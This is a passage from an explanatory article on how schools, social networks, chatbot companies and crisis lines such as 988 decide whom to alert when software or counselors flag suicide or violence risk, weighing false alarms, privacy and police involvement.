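The 13-year-old in Tennessee who joked about killing Mexicans is an example. Earlier that year, the state had passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement immediately. A school that takes such a law literally may feel it has to report even a joke. The girl spent a night in detention, and a court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

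In Florida, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. Her school's monitoring software was not involved in the arrest.

Deleting a message doesn't necessarily prevent an alert. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed had already recorded the words, and the students "were taken away like five minutes later," according to a student journalist who had interviewed the teacher.

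There is no national count of such cases, but police contact does not seem unusual. WHYY cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 44% of teachers knew of at least one student at their school whom police had contacted because of flagged behavior. The 44% is a share of teachers, not of flagged students, so one incident in a large school could account for dozens of answers. Some of the contacts were surely justified.

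### Students reached in time

The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* reported that a police officer's flashlight woke a mother in Neosho before dawn. The school district's software had been tracking what her 16-year-old daughter typed on a school laptop. The visit began much like the one in Connecticut, but this girl was in real danger and went to the hospital.

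Gaggle's letter to the senators contains a similar story. One Friday evening, the principal of Keene High School got an alert about a student while the district's database was down. He, the assistant principal and the chief of police raced to the school to find a paper copy of her parents' phone number. They reached her mother, who got to the student just before she could act. The mother had not known how much her daughter was struggling.

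A company naturally picks its best stories, and they don't show how often the software saves a life, even if it's hard to read this one and wish the software had been switched off. To show how often that happens, the vendors offer counts of lives saved.

Gaggle claimed to have helped save 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year. Railton (2021) explains in *Suicide & Self-Harm*, a post on Gaggle's blog, that the company counts a life as saved if the district reported it as saved or if the student had written a "clear and definitive plan". A student can therefore count as saved even if Gaggle never learned what happened next.

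The figure of 1,408 prevented deaths is also too large to take literally. Gaggle served 5.2 million students that year, so if the figure were right, at least 27 per 100,000 of them would have died by suicide without it. That is about twice the overall US rate of about 14 per 100,000, and the rate for schoolchildren is lower than for adults. It is much more likely that most of the 1,408 would have survived anyway. Many of them probably still needed help, and some may well be alive because of an alert, but we can't tell how many from the count.

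Gaggle claims to have saved 1,088 lives in 2024–25, equal to about 4% of that year's emergency phone calls. It doesn't say how many of the other calls were false alarms.

Independent research hasn't shown whether these monitoring tools prevent harm. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called them "unproven" (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*). Two years later RAND, a research organization, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to The Independent. School staff and health care providers did tell RAND's researchers about real successes, K-12 Dive reported. But according to an essay in Time about the RAND research, studies had not examined how many at-risk students the programs miss, or documented how schools and police respond to alerts and what happens to the students. In 2025 O'Daffer and colleagues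 still reported a lack of research on whether the products prevent harm.

The "scant evidence" doesn't show that the tools fail, because suicide is rare enough among schoolchildren that even a large district couldn't tell from its own numbers whether monitoring had saved anyone. A study would have to pool hundreds of districts and compare early adopters of the software with later ones. Gaggle alone has more than 1,500 client districts, so this should be possible.

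An evaluation of the monitoring software would also need to cover what else the money could have bought. Gaggle typically charged less than $6 per student in 2021, so a district of 10,000 students would have paid less than $60,000 a year, roughly one counselor's salary. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that don't have enough counselors.

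### How schools can reduce false alarms

Human review removes many false alarms before a school sees them. In 2024–25, Gaggle's reviewers checked 8.7 million items and passed on about one in 18. In Lawrence, school officials then dismissed almost two-thirds of what they received. Both steps seem useful because the vendor's reviewers can handle the volume and the school's staff know the student and the assignment.

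The drawback of the BPS101 proposal is that a "high" alert that arrives on Friday night waits until the next school day, usually Monday. That delay is fine if a homework essay triggered the alert, but it could be disastrous if the vendor's reviewer should have rated the alert "imminent". The quality of those reviewers therefore matters a lot, and it is in dispute. Students who sued the Lawrence district allege that Gaggle outsources its reviews to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

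Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of a human review team on that company's website. They reported the same about Gaggle and were wrong, so this isn't conclusive. If they are right about ManagedMethods, Lawrence's own staff now have to catch every false alarm.

Calling parents before police is another way to make mistakes less harmful. A parent can check on a child in seconds and often knows about the poem or essay that set off the alert. GoGuardian's reviewers don't call parents, and Lightspeed alerts only school officials, so schools using these products have to call parents themselves. But parents are not always the right people to tell. An alert can reveal to a family that their child is gay, and some children are in distress because of what happens at home.

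Calling a parent prevents a mistake only if the school is willing to believe the parent's answer. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student in Marana, Arizona, who typed a joke about shooting up the school while drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He read the joke aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her in less than an hour. She explained that it was a joke, and the boy had a spotless disciplinary record, but the school suspended him anyway. The family has sued, and the case is before a state trial court.

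If no parent answers, a district can send a counselor or a mental health crisis team before it sends an officer. Securly's *Pro Tip* advises schools to keep on hand the numbers of the local authorities they plan to call, such as police or crisis teams. Which numbers a school keeps may determine who goes to the student's home. A counselor can ask what the student meant, which is all the officers in Connecticut needed to do. When a student may already be hurt, as in Neosho, the fastest responder is usually the better choice, even if that is the police.

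A false alarm can even be useful when a counselor handles it, though that seems unlikely with a police visit. Chele Pierce, a high school counselor in Vancouver, said alerts give her a chance to meet students she doesn't know and build a relationship with them.

Finally, schools could publish what happens after each alert. Companies don't publish their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a district keeps and releases its own records. Colorado's school tip line, Safe2Tell, shows that publishing outcomes regularly is feasible, although its reports come from people rather than software. It received 591 reports in July, and the most common outcomes were 134 welfare checks, 133 parent notifications, and 21 cases in which a student got counseling (Safe2Tell, 2026).

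According to Safe2Tell's *December Report 2025* (2026), 97.8% of the school year's reports were valid, 1.5% were false and 0.7% were misuse. "Valid" probably means that the person reported a sincere concern, so a sincere but mistaken report would still count. To measure false positives, a district would need to publish how many alerts it dismissed, how many led to police contact, and how many students a hospital examined and then released. Those numbers would make Polk County's 72 hospitalizations much easier to judge.

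In Lawrence, students had to go to court for far more basic information. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that its monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but didn't tell the court it had switched to ManagedMethods. Student journalists requested the contracts and internal messages about the switch and waited months for a meaningful response. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open records law. The court has scheduled a jury trial on the monitoring itself for January 2027.

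## Deciding whom a chatbot or social network should tell

When a school gets an alert, someone there usually knows the student, but a chatbot company may have little more than an email address, an estimate of the user's age and the text of the conversations. It therefore has to decide whether to tell someone who could find out more.

### From a helpline to the police

The least intrusive response is to show the user a helpline and tell nobody else. A user who was joking or writing a novel can ignore it, but so can someone in danger. The chatbot may also stop responding safely. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Some helplines can also send emergency services, so even this response doesn't guarantee privacy.

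A company can also make it easier for users to contact someone themselves. OpenAI said it was considering one-click messages or calls to friends and family, with suggested wording. A user whose message had been misread wouldn't use the option.

Alerting a parent takes that choice away from a teenager, but a parent is responsible for the child, often lives in the same house and can remove dangerous objects. However, as with school alerts, the trouble may be at home, and a frightened or angry parent can make it worse.

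For adults, the closest equivalent is a contact they have named in advance. The user can leave out an abusive relative and pick a friend who stays calm. But the user has to do this before a crisis, and the people who most need such a contact may have nobody to name or may not want to be stopped.

Police can reach someone at any hour, even when nobody answers the phone. They can also take that person to a hospital against their will, based on a report from a reviewer who has never spoken to that person. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, compared OpenAI's reluctance to call the police with the duties of therapists, who don't always have to report self-harm but must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. The comparison is a fair challenge to a company that knows of an immediate risk, but a therapist can ask the client what they meant and has usually met them before.

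Suppose software flags 100 people and 15 of them are in danger. If the company shows all 100 a helpline banner, 85 people see one they didn't need. If it alerts a relative each time, there are 85 awkward phone calls, and if it calls the police each time, there are 85 unnecessary visits. A company that uses several of these responses therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

### Facebook's suicide detection from 2017

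In March 2017, Facebook began testing software in the United States that looked for posts suggesting a risk of suicide, and it was willing to call emergency services from the start. In November it announced an expansion to other countries. The software also treated comments from friends, such as "Are you ok?", as a signal. This was sensible because friends know things about a person that neither the software nor a reviewer can see.

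Reviewers then decided whether to offer the user support or contact local first responders. Facebook said in November 2017 that its detection software had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people, or nearly ten a day. Neither number shows how many of these people were in danger.

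Natasha Singer described one of these checks in The New York Times in December 2018. Facebook had called the police in Ohio about a woman who had posted that she intended to kill herself when she got home. When officers found her, she said she had no such thoughts, but one of them told her she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in police custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. The officer may have been right, since people in danger sometimes deny it. But if Facebook's reviewers had misjudged her, she could have said little to correct the mistake.

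Facebook left the European Union out of the program. European law gives special protection to health data, which plausibly includes an estimate that someone is suicidal, whether or not the person agreed to the screening. In 2020 Instagram, which Facebook owns, began using similar software in the EU to hide or remove posts automatically. It did not send those posts to reviewers who could call emergency services, and said it was still discussing that step with the Irish data protection regulator. This spared Europeans police visits over wrongly flagged posts, but a post could also disappear without anyone checking on its author.

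### How OpenAI's policy changed

OpenAI at first took the opposite position, writing on August 26, 2025, that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company that same week.

Three weeks later, the company announced a different rule for teenagers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement came hours before families testified about chatbots at a US Senate hearing, and that child advocacy groups called it insufficient.

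The rule depends on OpenAI's guess about who is a teenager. Altman wrote that the company would treat a user as under 18 when it was unsure of their age. That is a cautious choice for content filters, but if OpenAI applied that choice literally to emergencies, the company could contact the authorities about a 25-year-old whom the software had mistaken for a teenager.

On September 29 OpenAI introduced the parent alerts that it defended as better than staying silent. A small team reviews each case and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. Altman had earlier written that the company "will contact the authorities", but OpenAI was still working out when and how to contact the police.

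Before a parent can get an alert, either the parent or the teenager must send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other must accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, each teenager can link to only one parent, and either can end the link at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager ends it. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations, before or after an alert.

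According to the security company Bitdefender, OpenAI aimed in 2025 to alert parents within a few hours, by every available channel. The alert would include advice from mental health experts on how to talk to the teenager, but not the teenager's exact words. Critics pointed out that teenagers at risk might refuse to link their accounts.

In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI mentioned notifying the police only about threats to others. For self-harm, it described offering crisis resources, encouraging users to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help. OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May.

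| Situation | Whom OpenAI may tell |
|---|---|
| Adult at risk of suicide, no trusted contact | Nobody; ChatGPT directs the user to help |
| Adult at risk of suicide, with a trusted contact | The contact, after human review |
| Teenager in acute distress, account linked to a parent | The parent, after human review |
| Teenager in imminent danger, parent unreachable | Possibly emergency services; the process was still unsettled in September 2025 |
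| Anyone who poses an imminent, credible threat to others | Police |

The first row is based on the August 2025 statement, which is still the clearest about adults, and the April 2026 policy, which is consistent with it. The word "currently" in the August statement allowed for a later change. The last row covers anyone who threatens both themselves and someone else, so OpenAI may still report a suicidal adult to the police.

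### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature partly fills the gap for adults. A user names one adult, who gets an invitation and has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature works only on personal accounts, not on business or university ones. A student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account therefore lacks this protection.

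Human reviewers read a conversation only after the user has seen a notice that ChatGPT may contact the person they named. This order gives users whose messages were misread some warning and lets users in danger speak to their contact first. The notice might also lead some people to stop writing.

If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, OpenAI notifies the contact by email, text message or WhatsApp, or in the app. In May OpenAI said the notification would mention self-harm, but the current help page refers only to suicide. If the newer wording reflects how reviewers decide, someone who self-harms without wanting to die might not set off an alert.

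The sample notification includes the user's name and a statement that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, but not how soon they might act. Leaving out the chat protects the privacy of a user who was misread, but it makes the mistake harder to find. If Maya's sister had seen the words "after Friday", she might have remembered that Friday was Maya's last day at work.

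OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives quite good advice for this situation:

- Start with a calm, general question about how the person is doing.
- If you are worried about suicide, ask about it directly. Research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts.
- If you can't reach the person, try another way, or ask someone else they trust to check on them.
- Contact emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm themselves or can't stay safe.

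The last point is hard to apply because a contact who can't reach the person can't find out whether they have a plan. Maya's sister skipped the third step and called 911, which is understandable at night. A neighbor with a key might have spared Maya the police visit.

OpenAI recommends choosing someone who is usually reachable and can check in, and talking to them beforehand. It would be even better to also agree on a second person who lives nearby, and on what to do if neither can reach the user.

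Trusted Contact also reduces the user's own privacy, since signing up means accepting that a stranger may read some very personal conversations. That seems a reasonable trade when an adult makes it knowingly, but it would be much harder to justify if the company made that choice for everyone.

### Referrals about threats to others

A case of violence created most of the pressure to call the police more often. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user who later killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Leadership decided the conversations did not meet the company's "higher threshold". Altman apologized to the community in April 2026.

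In this case, software had flagged the right person, and people had read the conversations. A more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing, because the error was in deciding whom to tell. That error is easier to see after the killings than it was in June 2025, when the reviewers would also have been reading other disturbing accounts whose users never hurt anyone.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get information to Canadian authorities quickly when it makes a referral about possible violence. Its April policy allows the company to call the police even if a user has not named all three of a target, a method and a time. This flexibility should lead OpenAI to report more people who are planning violence, but presumably also more who are angry, writing fiction or unwell.

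OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, but gave no breakdown. These referrals concerned possible violence, so the figure is not a count of suicidal users reported to the police. According to Rijo, the company said that referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as support.

One of those reports was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If those 54 days were continuous, his detention began around June 20, so the referral came before the third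 quarter and was not one of that quarter's 200.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, the omission is serious whether or not he is guilty, because one side of a conversation may not show whether the user was confessing a plan, playing a role or answering the chatbot's question.

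In this case, a chatbot company's report led to weeks in detention. But the detention was criminal, over an alleged threat to a child, so we can't infer from it how police or doctors would treat someone whom OpenAI reported as suicidal.

OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 that will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or error rates for its age estimates. To judge false positives, readers would need to know how many referrals the police considered unfounded and what happened to those users before the police reached that conclusion.

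Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Its update to *Introducing parental controls* excludes fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger from these alerts. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account over repeated talk of violence. An alert to a parent would have been a much better first response to the Tennessee girl's joke than an arrest.

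### When nobody gets an alert

If OpenAI is right that most of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests ended before the parent alerts became active, the missing alerts are little evidence of how well the software recognizes danger. But a delay of several hours in activating alerts would still matter, because parents may well link an account on the evening they become worried.

An alert also depends on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager. The institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI has since said that it has strengthened its age estimates and now keeps checking for new signals, but a correct estimate still doesn't link the account to a parent.

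The less intrusive response, referring users to crisis help, was also unreliable. After OpenAI launched the teen version in August, ChatGPT failed to make this referral in more than one in four of the cases where the institute thought it should. People looking for failures wrote the test prompts, so the rate among real teenagers may differ. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it keeps full control over its results.

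The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had worked with OpenAI on the original parental controls and called them "a good starting point". By October 2026 the institute was asking OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product was safer. Its main worry about the alerts was that a parent who expects one may take silence as a sign that all is well, and pay less attention than a parent with no alerts.

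Staffing may be another cause of missed alerts, because the review team that the Pulitzer Center story described could fall behind. Suppose that 1% of the roughly 1.5 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent had a trusted contact, and that the software sent all those cases to reviewers. The team would receive 15,000 cases a week, or about 90 an hour. At ten minutes each, OpenAI would need 15 reviewers on duty at all times, which means more than 60 full-time employees.

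The real numbers may be much lower, since the software may forward only the most alarming cases. But a company with too few reviewers must raise the threshold for review and miss more people in crisis, let cases wait beyond its one-hour target, or have reviewers read faster and make more mistakes. Hiring more reviewers is one of the few changes that could reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms.

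### What other companies do

Other companies have mostly leaned toward referring users to helplines rather than alerting someone else. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its Claude app uses a classifier to check for signs that a user may be at risk and shows a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic requires its users to be adults, so alerting parents is rarely an issue. Google's Gemini also refers users to crisis hotlines.

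Meta alerts parents if their children repeatedly search for self-harm topics on Instagram, according to The Verge Today. Requiring repeated searches should avoid some false alarms, such as when a student looks something up once for a class. But a student working on a long assignment might still set off an alert, and the system would miss a teenager in crisis who searches only once.

In March 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, introduced a weekly email that tells parents how long their teenager spends on the app and with which characters. The email includes nothing from the chats, so it can't alert parents to a crisis. Late that year the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations. This avoids the decision about whom to tell, though some of those teenagers will have taken the same conversations elsewhere.

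None of these policies can help if the chatbot doesn't recognize that something is wrong. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions that affect about 20% of young people. If a teenager never mentions suicide directly, the chatbot might therefore neither suggest a helpline nor alert anyone.

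### Privacy and the bereaved families' answer

The most basic privacy objection is that a company can't find the few people in danger without scanning everyone else's messages too. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, the German technology site heise online asked the company whether this meant it scans all chats. Altman has argued that conversations with AI should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer, except when there is a threat to life. But software can only find those exceptions by also checking the conversations that don't qualify, which are nearly all of them.

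People also read these conversations for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Someone who keeps a suicidal thought from ChatGPT because a stranger might read it therefore has a reasonable fear. A person who fears a police visit has even more reason to keep quiet, and could then lose the only place where they had talked about it. Nobody knows how many people react this way, and it would be hard to measure because the conversations never take place.

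Safety rules also restrict free expression. Altman wrote that ChatGPT would help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but would not discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager even in creative writing. The rule for teenagers closes a loophole for those who present a real plan as fiction, but it also prevents a 17-year-old from getting help with a serious story about a friend's suicide.

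Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* acknowledges that people have used child safety to weaken privacy protections, but questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict. Trusted Contact partly supports that view, since it gets help to an adult without showing their messages to anyone they know.

Bereaved parents answer that privacy did not protect their children. According to the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI, the 16-year-old told ChatGPT that only it knew about his suicide attempts. His mother, Maria Raine, said the chatbot knew he was suicidal "with a plan" and that it "doesn't do anything", as eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reported.

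In a case like that, telling a parent seems more important than any privacy interest. A 16-year-old who describes earlier attempts and a current plan is giving about as clear a warning as anyone could in writing, and a false alarm would have meant a painful conversation for the family. His case strongly supports alerting parents, but it is a weaker argument for calling the police about adults, because their messages are often less clear and a police response can do more harm.

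Adults who confide only in a chatbot are the hardest group to help. The 29-year-old woman in NPR's story was too old for a parental alert. Trusted Contact might have helped her, but only if she had named someone before she decided to confide in ChatGPT alone.

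## Sending police to check on someone

Chatbots and social networks in the United States usually refer suicidal users to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline when they refer them to a crisis line. The lifeline is a federally funded network of more than 200 independent centers whose counselors answer calls, texts and online chats. It has received 23.3 million contacts since its launch in July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

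A counselor can ask what the person meant, which software and reviewers usually don't do. If Maya had texted 988 that nobody would have to put up with her after Friday, the counselor might have learned about the job by asking one question. But a 988 counselor can also send the police to someone who doesn't want them.

### What a 988 counselor must try first

Counselors must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If someone has thought about suicide, the counselor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability and any "buffers", such as people they feel close to.

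988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) allows dispatch without consent if a suicide attempt is in progress or the person is at imminent risk, meaning the counselor believes they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future if nobody acts. Under the accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a counselor may find imminent risk if someone wants and intends to die and is able to kill themselves. The counselor can rely on another person's report of what the person at risk said.

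Even then, the counselor must first look for a less invasive way to keep the person safe, such as a safety plan, a friend who can stay the night or a visit from a mental health team. If the person remains unwilling or unable to act to keep themselves safe, the counselor must request emergency services, with or without the person's consent. The counselor therefore has discretion mainly in judging whether the risk is imminent.

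Under the policy, a supervisor must be available at all hours and should ideally approve a dispatch beforehand, but that approval isn't mandatory. Afterward, a supervisor reviews every dispatch, preferably within 72 hours, and considers whether a gentler approach could have worked. Those reviews could reveal many excessive responses, but the policy doesn't require centers to publish the findings.

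The policy also doesn't define "very near future" in hours or days. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from 988's administrator, acknowledges that two counselors may judge the same situation differently. In 2007, before the network had a policy on imminent risk, one center sent emergency services for 0.5% of its calls and another for 8.5%. Different callers may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

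### How 988 finds someone who won't give an address

988 can't trace a call the way 911 can. If someone won't say where they are, the counselor gives 911 the person's phone number or, for an online chat, their IP address. 988 Lifeline acknowledges that this information often doesn't match their real location.

A 911 center can then ask the phone company for a location. An official from a 911 association said in Communications Daily (2023) that this took 15 to 90 minutes. Such a delay could be fatal during a suicide attempt.

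Since September 2024, 988 has used callers' approximate location to connect them to a nearby center. This data doesn't reveal a caller's precise location, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. 988 still routes texts by the phone's area code, so a text may go to a center in a state the texter left years ago, but this should change by April 2027.

### How often 988 sends emergency services

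988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* states that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent.

Drapeau's paper contains the most detailed numbers. Local centers that reported data from late 2019 to September 2023 requested emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. In 16,402 cases, about one in 120 of all calls, the caller had not agreed. In another 5,578, responders could not find the person, and the records don't show whether there was consent. The remaining 43% of dispatches were clearly voluntary.

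These figures are rough because centers chose whether to report, and the number reporting fell from 92 to 20. If the rate of one call in 120 held across the 15.8 million calls to 988 since its launch, there would have been well over 100,000 dispatches without consent.

Other lines have different rates. Britton, Bohnert and colleagues counted dispatches at the Veterans Crisis Line, 988's partner for veterans, in *Analysis of veterans crisis line data*. Crisis Text Line, a separate nonprofit, gives its own figure in *Interconnected Issue #1*.

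| Line | Period | Contacts that led to an emergency dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 988, local centers that reported | 2019–2023 | 2.0% of 1.97 million calls |
| 988, national backup centers | 2019–2023 | 1.7% of 1.16 million calls |
| Veterans Crisis Line | 2019–2020 | 4.0% of 1.44 million contacts |
| Crisis Text Line | Not stated | Under 1% of conversations |

The veterans' rate may be higher because the callers are in more danger, because responders have a lower threshold, or both.

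A dispatch may bring paramedics instead of police. CBS News reported that 988's data didn't make clear what share of involuntary dispatches brought officers. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), which profiles state mental health agencies, found that in the median state 1% of contacts with crisis centers led to a police dispatch.

Maya's sister could have called 988 instead of 911. The counselor would have had to try to reach Maya directly, perhaps through a three-way call, though that would have failed while her phone was off. In 2021 data from 163 centers, emergency services became involved in 48% of cases where someone called about another person at imminent risk. Consent is much harder to get from someone who isn't on the line, and counselors sent help without the person's consent in 28% of these cases and with it in 16%. When people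 at imminent risk called for themselves, the shares were about 26% each.

### What happened on 491 high-risk calls

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examines what counselors do when they think a caller may soon die. In 2012, counselors filled in a form after each such call, and the study covers 491 calls taken by 132 counselors at eight centers.

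On 76% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step, such as making a safety plan or having a friend stay with them. On 39%, counselors judged that the risk had fallen enough that no rescue was needed. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19% of the calls and without it on 25% (121 calls).

Those 121 dispatches were based on different kinds of evidence. Drapeau's summary of the study implies that an attempt was in progress on 99 calls, and that counselors sent help without consent on 47 of them. False positives should be uncommon among those 47. The other 74 dispatches depended at least partly on a prediction about what the caller would do next.

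The study can't show how many of those predictions were right, because its data are the counselors' own accounts, written just after the calls. A counselor who has just sent police to someone's home has a reason to remember the danger as serious.

A more recent study gives limited evidence of how often counselors misjudge callers. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed about 500 people whom counselors had identified as suicidal. Fourteen of them, or about 3%, said they had not been suicidal when they called, though some may have been embarrassed to admit that they were. However, a counselor can be right that someone has suicidal thoughts and still overestimate how soon they will act.

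### How Crisis Text Line ranks its queue

Crisis Text Line uses software at an earlier stage, to decide which texter a counselor should answer first. According to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from about 2017, developers trained a model on the opening messages of texters whom counselors later classified as high-risk. They tested it on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported 90.2% accuracy, with 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses than the previous version.

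Because high risk is rare, most of the alarms could be false even with 90.2% accuracy. If one texter in 100 were at high risk, and the model were right 90.2% of the time both for those texters and for everyone else, only about 8.5% of the people it moved up the queue would be at high risk.

That rate is acceptable for ordering a queue, though it would be terrible for deciding when to send police. If a texter is ranked too high, they get a quick reply and others wait a little longer. A counselor talks to the texter before anyone sends emergency services.

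Software that moves urgent texts up the queue can help a great deal when a crisis line is busy. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an evening in December 2017 when a viral Instagram post brought a record number of texts. The software moved someone who had already attempted suicide to the top of the queue, a counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

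### Lines that won't send police without consent

Some crisis lines, including Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for trans people, refuse to dispatch anyone without the caller's agreement. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that all lines should end non-consensual interventions. WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024) reported that nearly 90% of the study's participants said they did not want contact with emergency services, and 80% did not want to go to a hospital.

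The participants may not be typical of 988's callers, but the fear is common in the general public too. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail.

Fear of a police visit may keep people from speaking openly to a crisis line, as it may with chatbots. A line that promises never to send anyone can have franker conversations with callers, but it accepts that some will refuse help during a suicide attempt and die.

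*Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (988 Lifeline, 2024) justifies intervention on the grounds that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention line is showing that part of them wants to live. Extreme distress can also keep a person from seeing alternatives, and psychosis or drugs can impair judgment further. On this view, a refusal of help during a crisis may not reflect what the person would want a week later.

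I find this argument convincing for an attempt in progress, when waiting may make the decision irreversible. It's weaker for a predicted attempt, and weaker still when a relative makes the call, because the person hasn't reached out.

Crisis line counselors can also be too reluctant to send emergency services. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on calls and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counselors were known to have sent emergency services in only six of them, and in 19 there was no sign that the danger had eased. These findings led to the network's first policy on imminent risk.

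Critics doubt that later revisions have made dispatch much rarer. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the 2022 version had dropped the term "active rescue" but was "not that different" in practice.

Better outcome data would help settle the dispute. In the most encouraging study, by Gould and colleagues in 2025, 88.1% of 437 suicidal callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. But the counselors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the study is evidence that the calls help and doesn't show whether sending emergency services does.

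Britton, Bohnert and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches*, found that within a month of a dispatch, 86% of veterans who had used the veterans' health system for mental health care in the past year used such care again, as did 62% of those who had not. Veterans with a dispatch were also more likely than other callers to enter a psychiatric hospital. The study did not measure whether these veterans were less likely to die.

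*Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) reports interviews with 40 veterans who had received a dispatch. The veterans said that contacting the line had connected them with care and may have saved their lives. They also described police as hostile and said the experience might keep them from contacting the line again. The Veterans Crisis Line has made more than 429,000 dispatches since 2007 (Veterans Crisis Line, 2026), so even a modest deterrent effect could affect many people.

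### What the officers know when they arrive

Because a 988 counselor can't transfer a caller to 911, the counselor has to describe the situation to a dispatcher. The dispatcher gives officers an address, the reported threat and anything known about weapons or earlier calls to the home.

Details and doubts disappear at each step. Maya's sister might tell 911 that she got an automated message about self-harm, that it didn't quote Maya, and that Maya isn't answering her phone. The report that reaches officers could easily be "suicidal woman, not responding." They would then reasonably prepare for an emergency.

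A dispatcher could help by telling officers where the report came from. Officers should approach the door quite differently if a sister heard the woman say something that night than if the sister got a notification from an app.

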